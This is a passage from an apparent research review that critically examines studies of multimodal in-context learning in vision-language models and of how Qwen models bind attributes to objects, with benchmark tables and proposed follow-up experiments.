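For the prediction about size (P1), Huang and colleagues compared two pairs of models on the six image-to-text tasks of VL-ICL Bench. Besides Open-MI, the tasks are counting objects with a given attribute (CLEVR), using invented words to say whether two photos show the same class (Matching), reading the text in a red box (TextOCR), and two versions of Operator Induction. In Operator Induction, the model has to work out from examples whether an unknown symbol means plus, minus or times. The interleaved version puts the two numbers in separate images. These are the accuracies in per cent.

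| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gain | IDEFICS-9B | IDEFICS-80B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 54.25 | 58.75 | 4.50 | 0.00 | 28.30 | 28.30 |
| Operator Induction, interleaved | 10.00 | 11.35 | 1.35 | 15.00 | 36.67 | 21.67 |
| Operator Induction | 8.35 | 8.50 | 0.15 | 14.44 | 21.67 | 7.23 |
| Open-MI | 58.75 | 62.75 | 4.00 | 59.17 | 61.50 | 2.33 |
| CLEVR | 5.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 | 30.33 | 32.43 | 2.10 |
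| TextOCR | 46.50 | 48.50 | 2.00 | 28.00 | 29.50 | 1.50 |
| Average | 30.56 | 32.89 | 2.33 | 24.49 | 35.01 | 10.52 |

The larger model scores higher than the smaller one on all six tasks in both families, which would be unlikely if size made no difference. But most of the gains are small. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gain on Open-MI is eight more correct answers if Huang and colleagues used the benchmark's 200 test queries, and the gain on ordinary Operator Induction is equivalent to less than a tenth of one query in a test set of 60.

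The average gain for IDEFICS, an older family of open models, is much larger at 10.5 points. Two tasks, Matching (28.30 points) and interleaved Operator Induction (21.67 points), account for 79 per cent of the six gains' total of 63.13 points, but neither is good evidence of better learning from examples.

The IDEFICS scores appear to come from Zong and colleagues, since ten of the twelve match the best scores they published for any number of examples, including zero. On interleaved Operator Induction, IDEFICS-9B scored 15.00 with no examples, and adding examples lowered its score to between 5 and 6.1. IDEFICS-80B scored 25.00 with no examples, and this 10-point lead accounts for almost half of the gap between the two models.

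In Matching, the answer is always one of two invented words, so a model that picked one at random would score about 50. IDEFICS-80B scored 28.30, well below that. It used the invented words more often than IDEFICS-9B, which almost never did, but its score is not evidence that it learned the relation between the images. LongVA-7B, another model in the benchmark, scored exactly 50.00 however many examples it was given, as a model would if it always gave the same answer.

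Zong and colleagues' "ICL efficiency" measure subtracts a model's performance without examples. It is the area between the model's accuracy curve and its zero-example score, as a share of the plot's total area. Averaged over the six tasks, it rises from 10.8 for IDEFICS-9B to 17.9 for IDEFICS-80B, so the larger model seems to benefit more from examples. But Matching and interleaved Operator Induction again account for 79 per cent of the increase, and on Open-MI the two models are nearly equal, at 42.1 and 42.5.

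Two other model families in the benchmark gave conflicting results on the effect of size. LLaVA-OneVision is a cleaner test of size because its versions, with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, share the same architecture and training data. The largest version improved with examples on every task that Zong and colleagues compared, while the two smaller ones fell below chance on Matching and interleaved Operator Induction as the number of examples grew. In the VILA family, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 50.3 per cent on Open-MI and the 7-billion-parameter model only 38.2 per cent. Size often helps multimodal ICL, but Huang and colleagues' word "consistently" is too strong.

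Open-MI may soon be too easy to show any effect of model size. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 answered every query correctly on a five-category version when given two or more examples per category. Qwen3-VL-30B reached 98.5 per cent with four examples per category, using the paper's own prompting method.

### Text-only ICL in larger models

P1 is interesting mainly because, in the small experiments, size helped multimodal ICL but made text-like ICL harder to learn and favoured memorisation. Many theories could explain better image results in larger VLMs, but fewer could explain size having opposite effects on images and text. Huang and colleagues tested released models only for the effect on images.

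Earlier work on language models seems to contradict the text half. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in the examples, for instance by marking positive reviews as negative, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows its prompt perfectly should score zero. Larger models followed the flipped labels more, while smaller ones relied more on associations from training. The label-permutation test for the small model is similar, but there larger models shifted towards memorised answers.

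*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend in Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, both with and without instruction tuning, using 16 examples per prompt. Comparisons should still keep instruction tuning constant, because it made models worse at following flipped labels, as *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) notes.

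The two sets of findings don't strictly conflict. In the small experiments, larger models needed more complex data before they relied more on ICL than on memorisation. Natural text may be complex enough to put language models of every size past that point, in which case larger size would no longer be a disadvantage. The small-model result could then still hold, but it would be hard to test on released models and would predict less about them.

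*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving VLMs the same task in text and in images. The model must name the odd one out in a group of objects, which may differ in shape or colour, and the examples show which of the two counts. These are the accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Text, no examples | Text, 4 examples | Images, no examples | Images, 4 examples |
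|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.80 | 88.40 | 45.20 | 63.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.00 | 80.47 | 43.60 | 76.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.40 | 91.40 | 44.60 | 72.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.00 | 89.67 | 48.00 | 78.80 |

In both families, the larger model of each pair does worse on text and better on images when given examples, which matches the prediction from the small model. Wang and Li designed the study to explain the gap between text and images, so they had no reason to favor this result.

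Still, this is one synthetic task, and the drop on text for Gemma-3 is less than two points. Another table in the same paper reports 69.09 instead of 63.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with four examples, so differences of about five points may reflect details of the set-up. A lower score on text also doesn't show that the larger model memorised more, because the answers are ordinary words for shapes and colours, and a model can't use stored associations to work out which feature counts in a given prompt. Repeating the comparison with permuted or invented labels would connect it more closely to the small model's trade-off.

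### Position encoding, class diversity, burstiness and skew

Some claims about the small model cannot be tested on Qwen2.5-VL. One is that ICL requires more complex training data when a model uses rotary position encoding (RoPE). Every version of Qwen2.5-VL uses RoPE, and replacing it with absolute encoding after training would break heads that had learned to depend on it. A finished model that can do ICL also shows only that its training data were complex enough. To find the threshold, researchers have to train models on data above and below it.

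Another problem is that the number of classes (K), burstiness (B) and skew (α) have no agreed meaning in natural data. In the synthetic task, a class is a cloud of points. In a set of photographs, "dog", "spaniel" and one particular spaniel could each count as a class, and K would vary enormously with the choice. Burstiness depends on the same choice, and on where one document ends and the next begins.

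Varying these statistics in the prompt cannot test the small-model claim that repetition during training causes the ability to develop, because it tests how an already trained model uses repetition. Researchers can easily raise a prompt's burstiness by giving Qwen2.5-VL more examples per category, and Zong and colleagues did something similar with other models by varying the number of examples.

The claim that the secondary modality needs little data also can't be tested on Qwen2.5-VL as released, because the model had so much visual training that its success can't show that a small amount would have been enough. Unlike the RoPE claim, this one can be tested without training a language model from scratch. Researchers could take the public weights of text-only Qwen2.5 and train several copies on image-text data, varying the number of kinds of object in the data for each copy.

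### Whether text is the primary modality

Text is clearly the primary modality of Qwen2.5-VL, judging by training order. *Qwen2-VL* reports another difference between text and images in the earlier model, whose pretraining loss counted only text tokens. The decoder therefore received images as input during pretraining but never had to predict them.

Text-based ICL also survives visual training fairly well. Zong and colleagues compared three older VLMs with their backbone language models on text tasks. With eight examples on TREC, a question-classification task, LLaVA-Next scored 71.0 per cent against its backbone's 70.4, and Qwen-VL-Chat scored 72.6 against 73.9. The third VLM did somewhat worse than its backbone, scoring 82.8 against 87.2. This fits the idea that VLMs inherit ICL from text, but the scores don't show which heads they use.

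*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) found that when VLMs learned from image-text examples in a prompt, the images made very little difference to performance, while the text mattered much more. Images were still useful for choosing which examples to include.

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) qualifies this. In captioning and classification, performance dropped significantly when the examples had random images or none, and adding more examples with random images made performance worse. With mismatched images, the models tended to output the most frequent words in the prompt. In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that the importance of each modality depends on the task.

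Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. If the question and answer format already make the task clear, the example images add little. In Open-MI, a model needs the example images to do better than guessing between the two names. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) still describes genuine visual ICL in current VLMs as contested, and cites evidence that apparent gains can come from copying, matching or majority voting.

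Wang and Li tested the causal role of images by making attention uniform over all image tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy with four examples fell from 69.09 to 45.44 per cent, about the same as without examples. This shows that the model needs to attend to particular parts of the images, but not that it needs the example images. The intervention apparently covered the query image too, and without a clear view of the query the model would fail even if it ignored the example images. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell to zero, far below its score without examples, which suggests more general damage. Applying the intervention only to the example images would be a better test of their role.

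*TwinICL* (2026) presents the same problems in text and in images. Scores were lower with images even when the prompt stated the task and gave no examples, so the gap can come from difficulty recognising what is in an image or keeping several images apart, rather than from difficulty learning from examples. For GPT-5.4, adding images without labels widened the gap on four of five tasks, though scores on the text version remained perfect. The same change didn't widen the gap for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

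Outside ICL, there is some evidence of a direct bias towards text. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) studied how models judge sentiment in video clips. One VLM judged a muted clip correctly but followed the sentiment of the words when it was also given the transcript. The paper hypothesizes that text has an advantage because the decoder learned from text first, which resembles the account of Huang and colleagues. But it also notes that text carries most of the training signal in sentiment datasets, so training order may not be the cause.

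None of these studies tests whether the ICL circuit is anchored in text. They change the contents of the prompt, but Huang and colleagues' claim is about which modality's training built the circuit. A VLM could use a circuit it learned from text and still depend completely on the images in the prompt, and Huang and colleagues think this happens on Open-MI.

### Models trained on images and text together

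When Huang and colleagues trained the small model on both modalities from the start, the asymmetry reversed and ICL depended mainly on the diversity of the secondary modality. Models that never had a text-only training stage are the natural place to look for this at a larger scale. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two such "native" models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four VLMs built from pretrained language models. They found a large difference in how visual information reaches the text, but they didn't study ICL.

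Every model in the comparison has a token that marks the end of an image. Serra and colleagues blocked attention from the text to either this token or all the image tokens before it. VQAv2 is a set of questions about images, and MS-COCO is a captioning task.

| Model | Task | Intact | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | VQAv2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | MS-COCO | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
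| Emu3 | VQAv2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | MS-COCO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VQAv2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MS-COCO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the information about an image reaches the text tokens through the end-of-image token. LLaVA-OneVision hardly uses that token, and the information goes directly from the many image tokens to the text tokens. Emu3 is closer to Chameleon in captioning, but its VQAv2 performance fell more when Serra and colleagues blocked the image tokens than when they blocked the end-of-image token, which contradicts their summary of the result.

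They also copied the end token's internal state from a picture of one animal into a run with a picture of another. This made the model favour the first animal in about 90 per cent of cases for Chameleon and 75 per cent for Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

This difference is hard to attribute to training order alone. Serra and colleagues suggest three contributing factors: training from scratch on both modalities, having to generate images, and an image tokenizer that captures low-level detail. Generating images is not sufficient, because two of the other models, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but started from language models, and neither has the narrow gate. The comparison can't separate the effects of the other two factors because Chameleon and Emu3 share both.

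The finding matters for a future transfer test because a token that summarises an image is much more like the small model's one-token items than the hundreds of patches in Qwen2.5-VL are. If a prompt for Chameleon put the name "dax" directly after the end of the dog photo, a previous-token head could copy a summary of the dog to the name in one step. The two-step circuit may therefore be easier to find in Chameleon than in Qwen2.5-VL, if Chameleon can do the task.

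Even a clear induction circuit in Chameleon wouldn't confirm the reversal, because the reversal is a claim about how ICL responds to different training data. Huang and colleagues' explanation also depends on the label coming directly after the secondary item. Web documents put text both before and after images, so it isn't obvious what their explanation predicts for a native model trained on such documents.

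### Training runs that could test these claims

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) shows that joint training at a moderate scale is feasible with public data. It trained four decoders with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, without a vision encoder or a text-only stage. Half of the tokens in every batch came from text and half from image-text data, all from named datasets. The main runs lasted 40 billion tokens, with an evaluation every billion. Other runs of 20 billion tokens tested changes to the training.

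The study measured how much images help the models predict text, not whether the models learn from examples. But runs with this design would be suitable for testing several of the claims above.

| Claim from the small model | What a test requires | A feasible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal training refines an existing circuit | Checkpoints from the first image onwards | Text-only Qwen2.5 with a new vision encoder |
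| The secondary modality needs little data | Copies of one text model, trained on more or less varied images | The same |
| Size helps ICL with images but not with text | Several sizes trained on the same data, tested on both | The four decoders of *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* |
| RoPE raises the data threshold | Paired runs with RoPE and absolute encoding on data of varying complexity | One of the smaller decoders |
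| Diversity and burstiness promote ICL, and skew opposes it | Repeat runs on resampled data | The same |
| Joint training reverses the asymmetry | Joint runs that vary the diversity of text and images separately, with labels after either one | The same |

The four decoders would reproduce the small experiments' test of the size claim for text but not for images. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of size for images to a decoder that already has in-context learning from text, and the four decoders have no text-only training stage. Testing the image half would also require a version of each size that learns from text first.

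The training data would need changes too. An average image-text sample in that study has 254 image tokens and 86 text tokens, so about 12 samples fit into a training sequence of 4,096 tokens. But the training blocks attention between documents, so a model rarely has one labelled image in context when it predicts the label of another. On the small-model account, such data would do little to make it learn ICL from images. Researchers could instead combine several labelled images into one document and choose how many show the same kind of object, to set burstiness directly as in the synthetic task. It is uncertain whether decoders of this size would then manage a task like Open-MI, and it would make sense to check that on one run before paying for the rest.

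## A second case: how models bind attributes to objects

If a prompt mentions a red circle and a green triangle, a model has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this binding. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) argue that training on images changes how a model binds words in text, whereas Huang and colleagues studied how training on text affects the way a model handles images. Buzeta and colleagues also worked in a different order. They noticed something odd in large Qwen models, trained a small transformer to look for an explanation, and then checked the explanation on the large models.

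### Text-only retrieval in three Qwen generations

Buzeta and colleagues compared text-only Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with the VLMs of the same generation, using prompts without images. In direct retrieval, the prompt lists facts such as "John lives in Mumbai" and asks where John lives. Indirect retrieval adds a second list of facts, such as "Orange is liked by John", and asks where the person who likes oranges lives, so the model has to find John first. The prompts had up to 400 of these relations. For each prompt length, the team generated ten contexts and asked about every entry. These are the average accuracies in per cent.

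| Generation | Direct, text-only | Direct, VLM | Indirect, text-only | Indirect, VLM | Gain on indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 34.5 | 39.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 48.2 | 63.5 | 15.3 |

Buzeta and colleagues claim "a clear and persistent advantage" for the VLMs on indirect retrieval. This holds for Qwen3. For Qwen2.5, the gain is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is √(1.4² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.4 points if the errors are independent. Qwen2 shows no visible gain.

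The pair with the largest gain is also the least well matched. In the two older generations, both models are "Instruct" versions, but the third comparison is between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, so differences in instruction tuning could account for some of the 15-point gain. The scoring rule accepts any output that contains the right city, which could favour whichever model writes more.

A gain on text is also unexpected given most earlier work. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reviews such comparisons and concludes that more of the evidence suggests multimodal training hurts performance on text. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA, a VLM built on the language model Vicuna, was much worse calibrated than Vicuna on text-only questions, meaning its confidence was a poorer guide to whether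 it was right. So the retrieval gain seems specific to certain models or tasks.

### The coloured-shapes task

To study the effect under controlled conditions, Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Its task has the same two steps as indirect retrieval. With ordinary words in place of the numbered tokens, a prompt with three objects looks like this.

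| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | red circle, green triangle, blue star |
| Associations | triangle: item 29; circle: item 25; star: item 20 |
| Query | green |

The model has to identify the green object as the triangle, then match the triangle to item 29. In the image version, tokens from a pretrained image encoder replace the context, while the associations and the query remain text.

The appendix describes a longer training sequence than the main text suggests. The last column gives accuracy on text prompts with more objects than the training maximum of eight.

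| Stage | Training | Accuracy beyond eight objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text only, building up to eight objects in shuffled order | 37.2% |
| 2 | Text with 100 noise tokens between neighbouring pairs | 57.5% |
| 3 | A simpler text task: name the shape that has a given colour, or the reverse | – |
| 4 | Images, with 8 colours and 13 shapes | – |
| 5 | 20 per cent image tasks and 80 per cent text tasks | – |
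| 6 | Text only, with all 216 colours and 216 shapes | 69.5% |
| 7 | Text with noise tokens again | 83.6% |

Guessing among the items in the prompt would give an accuracy of 10 per cent with ten objects and 3 per cent with 32, so even the first model does much better than chance. Buzeta and colleagues trained four text models from different random seeds, then continued training each one separately with three image encoders. They left one of the 12 resulting runs out of the averages because it diverged.

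Buzeta and colleagues write that the curriculum in the first stage ends by increasing the context's capacity to "up to 32 items", but they also state that no training context had more than eight objects. They probably mean that the model learned 32 different item labels, because accuracy drops sharply just above eight objects, which would be strange if the model had trained on contexts of 32.

### What the noise control rules out

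An image can take up 196 tokens, so training on images involves much longer sequences than training on eight pairs of words. The longer sequences alone might help the model handle long text prompts. The noise tokens test this possibility because they lengthen the sequence but the model cannot attend to them.

With eight objects, the noise stretches the context from 16 tokens to 716. A test prompt with 32 objects has only about 160 tokens, so the noise-trained model had trained on longer distances than any in the test, though not on every distance in between. It still reached only 57.5 per cent. Unfamiliar sequence length therefore can't fully explain the low score, and something about the number of objects must also matter.

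However, the control doesn't isolate the effect of images. Buzeta and colleagues present the model that scored 69.5 per cent as one without noise training, but in their appendix they call the noise stage a prerequisite for image training. The model had therefore been through the noise stage and the simpler colour-and-shape task before it was trained on images, so the rise from 37.2 to 69.5 per cent combines the effects of all these stages.

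The score after noise training, 57.5 per cent, is a fairer starting point. The gain from there is 12 points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent (√(6.8² + 3.3²) ≈ 7.6 points). The 11 image-trained runs aren't fully independent, however, since they come from four text models. Comparing 57.5 with 83.6 per cent gives better evidence, because both models finished with noise training. That gap of 26 points is about 3.7 standard errors.

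Even this comparison leaves other explanations open. The image-trained models also received more text training and went through the third stage, which directly rewards linking a colour to its shape. Neither the noise-trained model nor the first text model had that stage. A fourth kind of model would settle this. It would go through the third stage and then receive extra text training in place of the images. If it also reached about 70 or 80 per cent, the images would not be responsible for the gain.

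### Three ways to retrieve a bound item

Buzeta and colleagues explain the gain by a change in how the model binds attributes to objects. They use a method from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) that distinguishes three ways of retrieving an item from a list.

- **Positional binding** retrieves an item by its place, such as "the second pair".
- **Symbolic binding** retrieves it by matching content, such as "the thing that goes with Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this lexical binding.
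- **Reflexive binding** uses a pointer that starts from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

The reflexive mechanism is less intuitive, but a decoder sometimes needs it because tokens can draw only on earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes too early to contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" token marked with tea. A pointer to "Tim" must first reach the later word "tea".

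Earlier work had emphasised tags that don't depend on content. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that language models add a vector, called the binding ID, to the items that belong together. Later studies, which *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews, suggested that these tags follow the order of the list, with one tag for the first group, another for the second, and so on.

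### The interchange intervention on one pair of prompts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell the mechanisms apart with activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention. They construct two prompts so that each mechanism predicts a different answer.

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
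| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The researcher copies the residual stream at the last token in one layer of the counterfactual run into the same place in the original run. The remaining layers then compute the answer from the original list, using the counterfactual prompt's description of what to retrieve.

| What the stored vector carries | Answer on the original prompt |
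|---|---|
| A position: the second pair | jam |
| A name to match: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the later layers use | tea |

The choice of layer matters because in a later layer, the stored vector already contains the answer to the counterfactual question, so the model answers "pie" just as it would with a reflexive pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They also tested a version where the counterfactual answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the chosen layer, but it did when they patched the next one. This indicates that the earlier vector held a pointer to the answer, not the answer itself.

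They applied the method to nine text-only models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, positional binding dominated for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, the positional signal spread over neighbouring positions, and in Gemma-2-2B positional binding accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Symbolic binding contributed most when the target came last in its group, and reflexive binding contributed most when the target came first.

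Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups to which the positional, symbolic and reflexive signals point. The score for group *i* is

Y_i = w_pos N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex 1{i = i_L} + w_ref 1{i = i_R}

where N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ of the curve depends on i_P, and the weights of the other two terms depend on where their signals point. For Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's output probabilities was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account with no spread reached only about 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

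Real language models thus mix the three mechanisms in proportions that depend on the item's position and role. Any single score for how "symbolic" a model is will therefore depend on the mix of prompts in the test.

### The shift in the small model

The difference was much clearer in the small transformer. On text prompts, all four text-only models relied on positional binding, while all 11 image-trained models relied on symbolic binding. Noise training alone made the model slightly more symbolic but left it mostly positional.

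Buzeta and colleagues also worked out which tokens exchange information, by blocking attention between pairs of tokens and by training probes. On the example prompt, the positional circuit works as follows:

1. The query "green" attends to "green" in the context and copies its place, the second pair.
2. The word "triangle" in the associations attends to "triangle" in the context and copies the same place.
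3. "Item 29" copies the place from the word "triangle" before it.
4. The answer position copies the place from the query and attends to the item with the same place.

No token combines "green" with "triangle". The two words are linked only because both lead to the second pair.

In the first symbolic circuit, "triangle" in the context copies "green" from the token before it. The later "triangle" attends to the earlier one and copies the colour, which then passes to "item 29". The answer position attends to the item that carries "green". In the second symbolic circuit, the query "green" attends to the "triangle" that carries "green" and copies the shape, and the answer position uses that shape to identify the item.

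The first symbolic circuit resembles the induction circuit that Huang and colleagues studied, but Buzeta and colleagues blocked attention between tokens across the model and didn't identify the heads responsible.

The clearest evidence for the shift comes from blocking the link from each shape in the context to its colour. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 in the text-only models and by 0.86 to 0.95 in every image-trained model after the sixth stage. In one image-trained run, a probe could also read the colour from the shape's token with 95 per cent accuracy after the second layer, while in a text-only run with the same seed, the probe's accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent.

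The return to text-only training may have brought back part of the positional circuit. In five of the 11 final models, accuracy also fell by 0.66 to 0.97 when Buzeta and colleagues blocked attention from the query to the matching colour in the context. That link is the first step of the positional circuit, and neither symbolic circuit includes it. Before the final text-only stage, blocking it lowered accuracy by at most 0.21 in any run. These models still counted as symbolic under the interchange intervention, and the link may have some other use, so the drop doesn't prove that the positional circuit returned. It does suggest that the description of two clean circuits is incomplete.

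Symbolic binding plausibly copes better with long lists because matching "green" works the same way with eight objects or 32, whereas the model may never have needed a tag for the twentieth place during training. But accuracy doesn't depend only on the kind of binding. Noise training raised accuracy by 20 points in the text-only model, which stayed mostly positional, and by 14 points in the image-trained model, which was already symbolic.

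### Translation invariance

Buzeta and colleagues hypothesize that the shift comes from translation invariance, the property that an object in an image remains the same object when it moves. Each pair in text has a definite place in a sequence, but a red circle can appear anywhere in an image. They argue that location is therefore useless for the visual task, which forces the model to match by content. They do not vary translation invariance in any of their experiments.

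The weakness in this argument is that an arbitrary location can still be useful for binding, as long as the colour and the shape share it. The text curriculum already shuffled the pairs, so the green triangle's position was just as arbitrary there, but the model used it as a temporary tag. The green colour and the triangular shape also share a location in an image, so a model could bind them by locating each one and comparing the locations.

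Other work suggests that released VLMs do something similar. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that they use locations in the image as "position IDs", which don't depend on what the object looks like. One set of heads computes the target object's position ID, and another uses it to retrieve the object's features. The paper calls this mechanism symbolic because the IDs behave like variables in a program, but in Buzeta and colleagues' terms it is closer to positional binding.

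*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that VLMs use information about the order of objects in an image, and that this information comes mainly from the vision encoder and less from the language backbone. Swapping the visual tokens of an image's left side with those of its right side, including the background, made the model name the colour of the wrong square.

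These studies used prompts with images, while Buzeta and colleagues measured binding in text after image training. Both findings can be true, since a model could bind by position in images and by content in text. But if position works well for images, image training alone shouldn't make a model stop using it.

It is also unclear how much the positions of objects varied in the small model's images. The formal definition of the task gives one image per object, in sequence, but the explanation describes shapes at arbitrary places within an image. If each object had its own image, the model could still identify an object by its image's place in the sequence, wherever the shape appeared inside that image.

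Another possible explanation is the pretrained encoder, whose vector for one patch may already contain both the colour and the shape. The decoder would then receive ready-made pairs and learn to work with them. This could produce a symbolic strategy even if every object always appeared in the same place.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training one group of models on images with a fixed layout, where the first object is always at the top left, the second next to it, and so on. Another group would see the same objects at random places in a single image. If translation invariance causes the shift, only the second group should become symbolic. Buzeta and colleagues also raise the possibility of doing the reverse, adding similar disturbances to text. Their noise tokens don't quite do this, because every gap contains exactly 100 of them, so the spacing stays regular.

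### Back to Qwen

Buzeta and colleagues then applied the interchange intervention to the six Qwen models, using the code and tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For each model, they divided the symbolic signal by the positional signal at the layer with the largest effect. A ratio of *r* means that symbolic binding accounts for r/(1 + r) of the two signals combined, a share that is easier to compare across models than the ratio.

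| Generation | Ratio, text-only | Ratio, VLM | Change in ratio | Symbolic share, text-only | Symbolic share, VLM | Retrieval gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | 0.116 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | 0.064 | 54.9% | 56.2% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | 0.644 | 64.5% | 71.1% | 15.3 |

The ratio rises in all three generations, but the text-only models start above 1, so symbolic binding already outweighs positional binding before any visual training. The small text-only model, by contrast, relied almost entirely on position. Qwen shows at most a modest shift toward symbolic binding, and in the first two generations the symbolic share rises by only one or two percentage points.

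Buzeta and colleagues overstate their findings when they write in the preprint that probes on the text-only Qwen models confirm "their reliance on positional heuristics". An object's colour was harder to decode from its shape token in the text-only models than in the VLMs. But probes show only what information is present, and the intervention ratios contradict a mainly positional account. The team judged that a full set of attention knockouts would take too much compute for models of this size, so nobody has shown that the Qwen models use either of the small model's symbolic circuits.

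The pattern across generations doesn't fit well with Buzeta and colleagues' conclusion that the shift towards symbolic binding "underlies the improved retrieval performance observed in VLMs". Qwen2 has nearly twice the change in ratio of Qwen2.5 but almost no gain in retrieval. Qwen2-VL also has a higher ratio than Qwen2.5-VL, yet it scores nine points lower on indirect retrieval. The shift and the retrieval gain appear related mostly because of Qwen3, which has the largest of both.

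A sample of three pairs with one extreme case can't show that the shift explains the gain. There could still be a real relationship, because other differences between generations could hide it and the two measurements come from different tasks.

The table also gives no uncertainty for the ratios. The changes for the first two generations could be smaller than the variation between two random sets of prompts. If each ratio were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. Repeating the intervention on resampled prompts would give an interval for each ratio and would take little compute.

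The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the last layer before retrieval, which may not be the layer with the largest effect. The strongest layer is the same in both models of each pair (layer 22 in the first two generations and layer 28 in the third), so the comparison is at least fair. Reporting the ratio for every layer would show whether the result depends on the choice of layer.

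### Other training that the VLMs received

Even a precise and reliable shift would not show that training on images caused it. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, was also trained on pure text and long documents after its text-only stage. Training on long documents could easily improve retrieval from long lists and might also change how a model binds attributes to objects.

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, reports that multimodal training made models worse on text than their backbones. Adding text-only instructions, which made up 17 per cent of the final 173,000 samples, reduced this decline, but the models were still considerably worse than their backbones. Two VLMs trained on the same images can therefore perform differently on text if the rest of their training data differs.

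The consistent direction in Qwen is weak evidence that turning a language model into a VLM makes its binding of text slightly more symbolic. It is weaker evidence that the images are responsible, because the VLMs also received other training that the text-only models didn't. The small experiment makes a role for images more plausible, but its extra training stages could also explain its result.

A controlled comparison would train several copies of one text-only checkpoint. The first copy would continue on text, and the second would receive the same text, in the same order, plus images. A third would receive the same text plus written descriptions of those images, to test whether the added content matters more than its visual form. All would need the same instruction tuning and several random seeds. Because the images give the second copy more total training than the first, a fourth copy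 should train on enough additional text to match the second copy's total.

Researchers have already run experiments of roughly this kind for other purposes. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) started from different text-only checkpoints of a model with about 1.4 billion parameters and varied the mixture of text and image captions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models with different combinations of 0 to 100 billion text tokens and 0 to 100 billion multimodal tokens. Adding visual tokens to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well the models predicted text on average. Binding could still have changed without much effect on that average, since few tokens in ordinary text depend on finding one entry in a long list. Running the retrieval test and the interchange intervention on such models would test the causal claim much more directly than comparing released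 Qwen models.

The link between binding and retrieval needs its own test. In indirect retrieval, the symbolic circuits would store "Orange" at the "John" token in one list, or pass John's name to the query, so that later tokens can find his city by matching content. Researchers could block only the attention paths that carry this information in Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, which would take far less work than a full circuit analysis. If symbolic binding explains the VLM's 15-point advantage, blocking those paths should remove most of it.

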